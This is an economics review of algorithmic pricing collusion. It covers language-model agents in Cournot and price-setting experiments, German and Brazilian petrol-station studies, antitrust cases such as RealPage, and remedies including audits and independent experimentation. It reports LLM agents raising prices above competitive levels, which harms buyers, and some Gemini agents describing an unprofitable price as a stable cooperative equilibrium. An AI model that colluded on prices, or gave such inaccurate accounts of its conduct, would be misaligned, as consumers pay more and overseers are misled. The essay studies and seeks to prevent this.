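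However, the grades measure how far firms specialise and how concentrated each good's production is, not how high prices are. Two identical firms that each made half the monopoly output of both goods would receive a grade of zero. Firms can also divide a market without raising prices. In the experiment by Ryan Lin and colleagues that this one builds on, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents often settled at about 80 units of a good for one firm and 5 for the other. With that experiment's demand curve, P = 100 − Q/2, and unit costs of 40 and 50, this total of 85 exceeds the Cournot output of 73, so buyers would pay 57.50 instead of 63.33. Each firm would earn about 1,440 across the two goods either way. The grades therefore show that the sanctions discouraged market division, but not whether the sanctions brought total output closer to the Cournot level.

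### Deliberate restraint or trial and error

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) argue in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* that language models restrict output deliberately. Their GPT-4 agents chose a firm's output and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost. They saw total market output and the price, but not the demand curve. GPT-4 reached the Cournot outcome in all three runs against a rival that always produced its Cournot output of 150 units, and in all three runs against a rival that played its best reply to the previous period's output.

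In nine runs of 300 periods, two competing GPT-4 agents cut output to as little as half the Cournot level. Average prices ranged from 1.1 to more than 1.8 times the Cournot price. In markets with five firms of unequal size, prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Cournot price, but they fell almost to that price when the two largest firms played best replies instead.

Deshpande and Jacobson give two reasons for ruling out a failure to optimise. The agents invested close to the most profitable amount, and from every position they reached, a switch to best replies by both firms would have led back to Cournot output in about three periods. But firms that learned by trial and error could produce all of this evidence:

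- Against a fixed rival, the win-continue, lose-reverse rule leads to the best reply. The best-reply rival was nearly fixed too, because in this market a cut from 150 to 130 units changes its own best output by less than one unit.
- A firm's investment affects only its own costs, so its rival's investment cannot mislead it. Its rival's output can.
- Calculating a best reply requires the profit function, which the agents did not have.

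Imperfectly aligned moves could also account for the prices. In this market P = 300/Q, and a firm that invests fully has a unit cost of 0.5. If each firm acts as if its rival moves r units with it, two equal firms settle at

P = 1/(1 − r).

The Cournot price is 1, so average prices of 1.1 to 1.8 correspond to r between 0.09 and 0.44. Perfectly aligned firms would keep cutting output, because buyers spend the same total whatever the price. In the sample run that Deshpande and Jacobson plot, the price rose gradually and then stayed within a range. Small, profit-guided steps would produce such a rise, but the agents could also have raised the price cautiously on purpose.

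The evidence from price-setting agents is mixed. In an example from Fish and colleagues, an agent planned to start just above cost and raise its price in increments, checking the effect on sales. This resembles trial and error, though a plan made in the first period does not show what the agent did later. Lee's Gemini and Claude firms started above the monopoly price and came down, as the rule predicts, but many then stopped changing their prices, which the rule does not allow. GPT-5 nano's plans contained no profit calculations and were mainly to stay near its rivals' prices. This is closer to the matching that people adopted in long laboratory markets, without the search for higher profit.

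Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets fit neither explanation. Their prices settled at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned at the one-shot equilibrium. A ten-cent cut would have raised a firm's profit by about 40 per cent if it had cut alone, and by nearly as much if all four firms had cut together. The agents nevertheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. Lee treats such statements as descriptions, not as evidence of why the models acted as they did.

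No one appears to have tested how well the win-continue, lose-reverse rule predicts a language model's decisions, so it is unclear whether these agents restrain themselves deliberately. Deshpande and Jacobson have published their data, which would allow a first test. If trial and error explains the high prices, r, calculated from the two agents' output changes, should predict which runs ended with the highest prices.

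## Evidence from real markets, and what competition law and design can do

Field studies can show whether prices rise when firms start using pricing software, but researchers seldom know how the software sets them. In all the markets described here, firms set prices rather than output. No study tests the win-continue, lose-reverse rule in a real market where firms set output, so the evidence bears on that rule only indirectly.

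### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. According to the trade press, AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

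Stations that buy software may differ from the rest, for example in the skill of their managers. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's support makes adoption cheaper but should not depend on conditions at one station.

| Stations | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| No competitor in the same postcode | Not statistically significant |
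| At least one competitor | +0.9 cents per litre |
| Two-station market, one adopts | None |
| Two-station market, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre (38%) |

Margins did not rise at stations without local rivals, as they should have if the software raised margins without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better. In two-station markets, margins rose only when both stations adopted the software. This counts against the explanation in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022), in which one firm with a superior algorithm raises prices across the market.

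Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. At about the same time, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting would not be profitable. They had identified adopters partly by how fast they responded, which partly explains the faster reactions but not the difference between responses to cuts and increases.

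This pattern does not look like trial and error. Under the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, a station that lost profit to a rival's price cut would reverse its own last move, so it would raise its price if it had just lowered it. The German stations behaved more like the people who learned to match each other in long laboratory markets. The delay is less informative. Frick reports that these prices change about once an hour, so a year contains nearly 9,000 periods. That is far too few for Q-learning as Calvano and colleagues simulated it, but more than enough for trial and error in a simple duopoly. Frick also notes that human price setters have taken about as long to learn to collude.

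The estimates have changed as the study developed. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its authors, report that margins rose by 15 per cent on average, up from the original 9, and by almost 40 per cent in markets of two or three stations where all adopted the software. MSI's (2024) announcement of a later talk by Ershov gives 30 per cent for such markets. The published article by Assad and colleagues (2024) keeps the central finding that margins in these markets rise only if every station adopts the software. It remains unclear whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same company, which matters a great deal for the law.

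### Online sellers and Brazilian petrol stations

Many Amazon sellers use repricing tools, which adjust their prices automatically. Leon Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that sellers cut their prices by about 17 per cent when they started using them, and that market prices fell by almost 10 per cent. The companies that make the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 per cent.

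This is good evidence that software can lead rivals to higher prices, but its designers intended it to do so, so the result does not show that independent learners raise prices by mistake. Resetting was also still rare in Musolff's data. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that in markets where shoppers had higher search costs, greater use of algorithms was associated with lower prices, relative to other markets. Algorithms that learn to avoid competition need not harm buyers, because restraint in bidding for advertisements can lower sellers' costs.

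The effect appears much smaller in Brazil, where a company called Aprix recommended daily prices to petrol stations. Aprix explained the Prisoner's Dilemma to prospective clients in its brochure and advised them in webinars that "Lowering price almost never pays off. Resist!" Economists at the competition authority compared Aprix's clients with other stations in the same municipality between 2015 and 2022, and estimated that adoption raised petrol prices by 0.5 to 0.8 per cent and ethanol prices by 0.7 to 1.1 per cent (Oliveira Neto, 2026, *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?*).

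These percentages are not comparable with the German ones, which refer to margins. In the 2021 German estimates, margins rose by 9 per cent, but prices rose by an average of 0.6 cents per litre, which would be less than half a per cent of a pump price of, say, €1.30. The Brazilian comparison may also understate the effect, because the comparison group was nearby stations, which could raise their prices too if Aprix's clients charged more. However, the authority's economists did not know when each station had adopted the software, so they used early 2020 for all of them. They warned that higher prices at client stations did not prove that the software had caused the increase.

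Petrol retailers can also learn to coordinate deliberately. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes firms that communicated through the prices they posted on a digital platform. After three years of price wars and experiments, they settled on a way of signalling that brought stable growth in profits. A researcher who saw only the average price might easily mistake this deliberate coordination for blind trial and error.

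### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and "concerted practices". In the Dyestuffs case of 1972, the European Court of Justice explained that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition, even without an agreement. In the Wood Pulp case of 1993, it held that parallel behaviour proves such a practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

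The law does not prohibit the high prices themselves. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities can rarely be certain that collusion caused a high price, and that they cannot inspect the pricing rule a manager has in mind. A prohibition must also leave a firm some lawful way to behave. A court can order competitors to stop discussing prices, but it can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price a rival displays across the road.

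Two firms that independently adopt the win-continue, lose-reverse rule would therefore probably break neither law. They exchange no information and need not know of each other, so they cannot knowingly cooperate. That would change if they chose the rule together. Managers who agreed to try small output cuts on the same day would be forming an ordinary cartel, even if they left every later decision to the rule.

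Some laws apply even without proof of a cartel. Brazil, for example, prohibits "influencing the adoption of uniform commercial conduct". Its competition authority used this provision against Aprix and settled the case in April 2026. Aprix agreed to pay about 70,800 reais (roughly $13,600), keep its clients' data separate and leave them free to reject its recommendations. It must also notify the authority whenever a group of its clients reaches a fifth of a municipal market. The provision suits a company that advises many competitors, but it would be harder to apply to two firms that had each written their own program and influenced nobody.

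Some economists have suggested prohibiting particular pricing rules, since a program's rule, unlike a manager's, can be read in its code. This would help against a program that punishes price cuts. But an inspector would find no mention of a competitor in the code of the win-continue, lose-reverse rule.

### Shared software and pooled data

Competitors that buy pricing recommendations from the same company are in a different legal position. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) explains why such a company could run a cartel well. It receives its clients' actual prices, so it can see who departs from its recommendations, and it can threaten to withdraw a service they value. But an agreement is difficult to prove, because discussing prices with clients is also a legitimate part of the company's work. Harrington also does not accept that firms would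 share confidential data only if they expected competitors to do the same, since a firm could gain enough from better pricing to make sharing worthwhile regardless.

He proposes checking how the clients' prices change as more competitors adopt the algorithm. Their average price should rise if they have an agreement and stay the same if they don't. This prediction is for an algorithm designed by a software company, and it can mislead when firms learn for themselves. In the duopoly with P = 120 − Q and no costs, if one firm follows the win-continue, lose-reverse rule while the other stays at 40 units, the price remains near 40. If both follow the rule, it rises to about 60, so the price increases with adoption without any agreement. The German finding that margins rose only when all the stations in a market adopted could therefore reflect either an agreement or independent learning.

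The largest case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. The United States sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the landlords agreed to share confidential data on leases and occupancy and to use software that aligned their pricing. The software also had "guardrails" that overrode its normal calculations and tended to push rents up. The government's theory relies on agreements and pooled information, not on programs that learned to collude on their own.

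Under the judgment that the government and RealPage proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical, landlords must remain free to reject recommendations, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. One of the landlords, Willow Bridge, has also settled, Law360 reports. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has told the court that the federal settlement does not resolve their own claims.

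Renters brought separate lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 landlords. Citing a filing of 15 October 2026, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements. The settlements do not establish whether the conduct was illegal or how much it raised rents. An analysis published by PYMNTS puts the best available estimate of the rent increase at roughly 1.5 per cent, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels.

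Courts have not treated the use of common software as enough to prove an agreement. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing software. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains that the hotels had decided independently to use it, and the court saw no other evidence of an agreement. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp would go further. In his view, as summarised by Oliveira Neto, sellers can fix prices without any contact among themselves if each gives up control by separately promising the software company to charge what it recommends.

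### New statutes and official guidance

California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a tool as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York's law bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several owners. RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court at the end of 2025. According to LexBlog, the court suspended enforcement against RealPage and its customers while it considered a preliminary injunction. A program that learns only from its owner's sales appears to fall outside both laws.

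European and British guidance puts more weight on responsibility. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms are liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm set their prices. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority takes a similar view and expects businesses to "understand, test and govern" their tools, as quoted by Conventus Law. This guidance makes a firm responsible for the prices its software sets, but it does not make independent trial and error a concerted practice, so those prices may still be legal.

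Official bodies have considered going further. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. In 2019 a British expert panel wrote that the law might need to change if further evidence of tacit coordination appeared. Italy's competition authority examined airline pricing algorithms for two years, but closed the inquiry in December 2025 without finding that they had led to collusive outcomes.

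### Penalising retaliation

If the law cannot reach independent algorithms, their designers might still prevent collusion. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, do this by changing what Q-learning algorithms maximise. They compare how often an algorithm makes each choice after its rival has deviated with how often it does so at other times. The total variation distance between these two patterns is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no choice in common. The algorithm then maximises

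profit − λ × distance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also insert invented experiences into the algorithm's learning, in which it deviates and its rival does not retaliate.

Combining the penalty with the invented experiences lowered the profit index from 0.88 to 0.003 in the price duopoly of Calvano and colleagues when λ was 0.2. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. With λ at 0.5, the combination also brought the index close to zero in a market with three firms and in a Cournot market. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, for two firms, a large enough penalty rules out collusive equilibria sustained by punishment. They acknowledge that high prices might persist without punishment.

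Two firms that follow the win-continue, lose-reverse rule are such a case. At monopoly output, both repeat the sequence 29, 30, 31, 30. Suppose the measure counts any output above the usual 30 as a deviation. A firm always produces 30 units after its rival has produced 31, but after the rival's other outputs it produces 29, 30 or 31 equally often. The distance is therefore 2/3, which wrongly suggests that the firm is retaliating. But the penalty takes the same amount, 2λ/3, from profit in every period, so it never changes whether profit rose or fell. Both firms make the same moves as before, and buyers still pay about 60.

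The invented experiences address the cause of the drift more directly. They give an algorithm the profit it would earn by deviating alone, which a firm misled by aligned moves does not know. But calculating that profit requires knowing the demand curve, and the win-continue, lose-reverse rule would need more memory to use the result.

### Abandoning choices that keep doing worse

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, set a standard that does not involve retaliation. A choice is empirically dominated if some other choice would have earned more in almost every period so far. A domination-avoiding algorithm learns to almost never make such choices.

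The win-continue, lose-reverse rule fails this standard. Once both firms have reached monopoly output, 31 units would always have earned a firm more than 30:

| Rival's output | Profit from 30 units | Profit from 31 units |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1,830 | 1,860 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 1,829 |
| 31 | 1,770 | 1,798 |

A domination-avoiding firm would stop producing 30 units, but a firm that follows the rule returns to 30 every second period.

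Nisan and Zerah prove that domination-avoiding algorithms eventually almost never make any choice that repeated elimination of dominated choices would remove. In the duopoly, if neither firm ever produces more than the monopoly output of 60 units, producing 30 always earns more than producing less, so both firms abandon outputs below 30. Against a rival that produces at least 30, producing 45 earns more than producing more, so they abandon outputs above 45. They next abandon outputs below 37.5, and the remaining range keeps narrowing toward the Cournot output of 40. In the price duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, the same process leaves only prices within two steps of the one-shot equilibrium, where a step is the largest gap between neighboring permitted prices.

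The guarantee does not extend to output markets with more than two firms, though domination-avoiding firms might still reach Cournot output there. With three firms, each firm's two rivals can together produce anything from 0 to 120 units. Every output from 0 to 60 is then the best reply to some total, so elimination removes none of them.

Many standard learning algorithms meet the definition of domination-avoiding, including some that remember past prices. A weaker and more common standard requires only that an algorithm do about as well over time as the best single price would have done. Nisan and Zerah construct algorithms that meet this weaker standard and still reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where buyers cannot walk away. Q-learning fails the stricter definition because it accepts lower profit now for higher profit later. Firms would have little reason to stop making that trade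 voluntarily, since domination-avoiding duopolists earn about 1,600 each instead of 1,800.

### Making experiments independent

Correlated experiments lead sellers to misjudge their own effect on demand, so a more direct remedy is to make the experiments independent. In the earlier example market, where a seller with price p and a rival at p′ sells 1 − p + ½p′ units, sellers whose test prices always moved together settled at the monopoly price of 1. If each seller also adds its own independent random change, with the same variance as the shared one, the price falls to 0.80. If the independent changes have nine times the variance of the shared one, it falls to 0.69, close to the one-shot price of 0.67.

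A seller gains by randomising, whatever its rival does. The table shows the profit of the seller whose choice labels the row. It leaves out the cost of the experiments, which is small if the price changes are small.

| | Rival does not randomise | Rival randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Seller does not randomise | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Seller randomises | 0.53 | 0.48 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, but one that benefits buyers. Sellers that understood the bias would want to remove it from their own estimates, so publicising the bias might achieve part of what regulation would. Sellers have less reason to do so if they pay a repricing service that runs everyone's experiments. An authority could require such a service to draw each client's test prices separately.

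Having firms move in turn is harder to enforce. It works only if each firm measures its profit before its rival moves again, so an authority would have to control when firms evaluate their results as well as when they act. Light and Wang mention an algorithm by Yang and colleagues in which firms experiment on a prescribed schedule and prices converge to the one-shot equilibrium. Competitors that arranged such a schedule among themselves would invite suspicion, so a platform or regulator would have to set it. Light and Wang also cite other researchers who designed algorithms that use small experimental price changes to support collusion with copies of themselves, but compete normally against anyone else.

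Rules about data can help or hinder this remedy. The proposed RealPage judgment would stop competing landlords in the same area from using the same substitute demand curve, which would remove one source of shared mistakes. It would also keep competitors' nonpublic rents out of the recommendations. This would prevent landlords from pooling that data, but software without access to rivals' rents may attribute their effect on demand to the landlord's own rent. Advertised rents would remain available, so this problem may be small.

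### What an audit can detect

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts with a trigger strategy. This test suits algorithms that rely on threats. To catch firms that reach high prices without threats, an auditor can calculate how much more a firm would have earned by choosing differently. In the duopoly, a firm at monopoly output earns an average of 1,799 per period, but it would have earned 2,025 by producing a constant 45 units against the same rival. The auditor can detect a problem from this gap of 226 without knowing its cause.

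Hartline and his co-authors have proposed audits of this kind that use only data from an algorithm's operation, but the data must contain some independent variation. If both firms always produced the same output, an auditor with one firm's records would see prices of 62, 60 and 58 at outputs of 29, 30 and 31. These points lie on the line P = 120 − 2q, which makes 30 units look like the most profitable output. The auditor would repeat the firm's mistake and find nothing wrong. Requiring firms to experiment independently would therefore help auditors as well as buyers.

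Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, warn against demanding independence in a broader sense. They study algorithms with no swap regret, meaning that a firm could not have gained by replacing one of its choices with another every time it made that choice. For each such algorithm and a broad class of opponents, they construct games in which the players inevitably generate information that helps them choose better than any fixed action would. They conclude that laws like California's and New York's, which they interpret as trying to suppress implicit communication between algorithms, conflict with competitive learning.

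The proof concerns specially constructed games. As Hartline and colleagues note, other researchers have proved that standard algorithms reach the one-shot equilibrium in some forms of price competition, and such information has no value at that equilibrium. Their objection is therefore strongest against a ban on every correlation between algorithms. It is much weaker against a rule that sellers must draw their test prices separately, which would still let them learn from whatever they observe.
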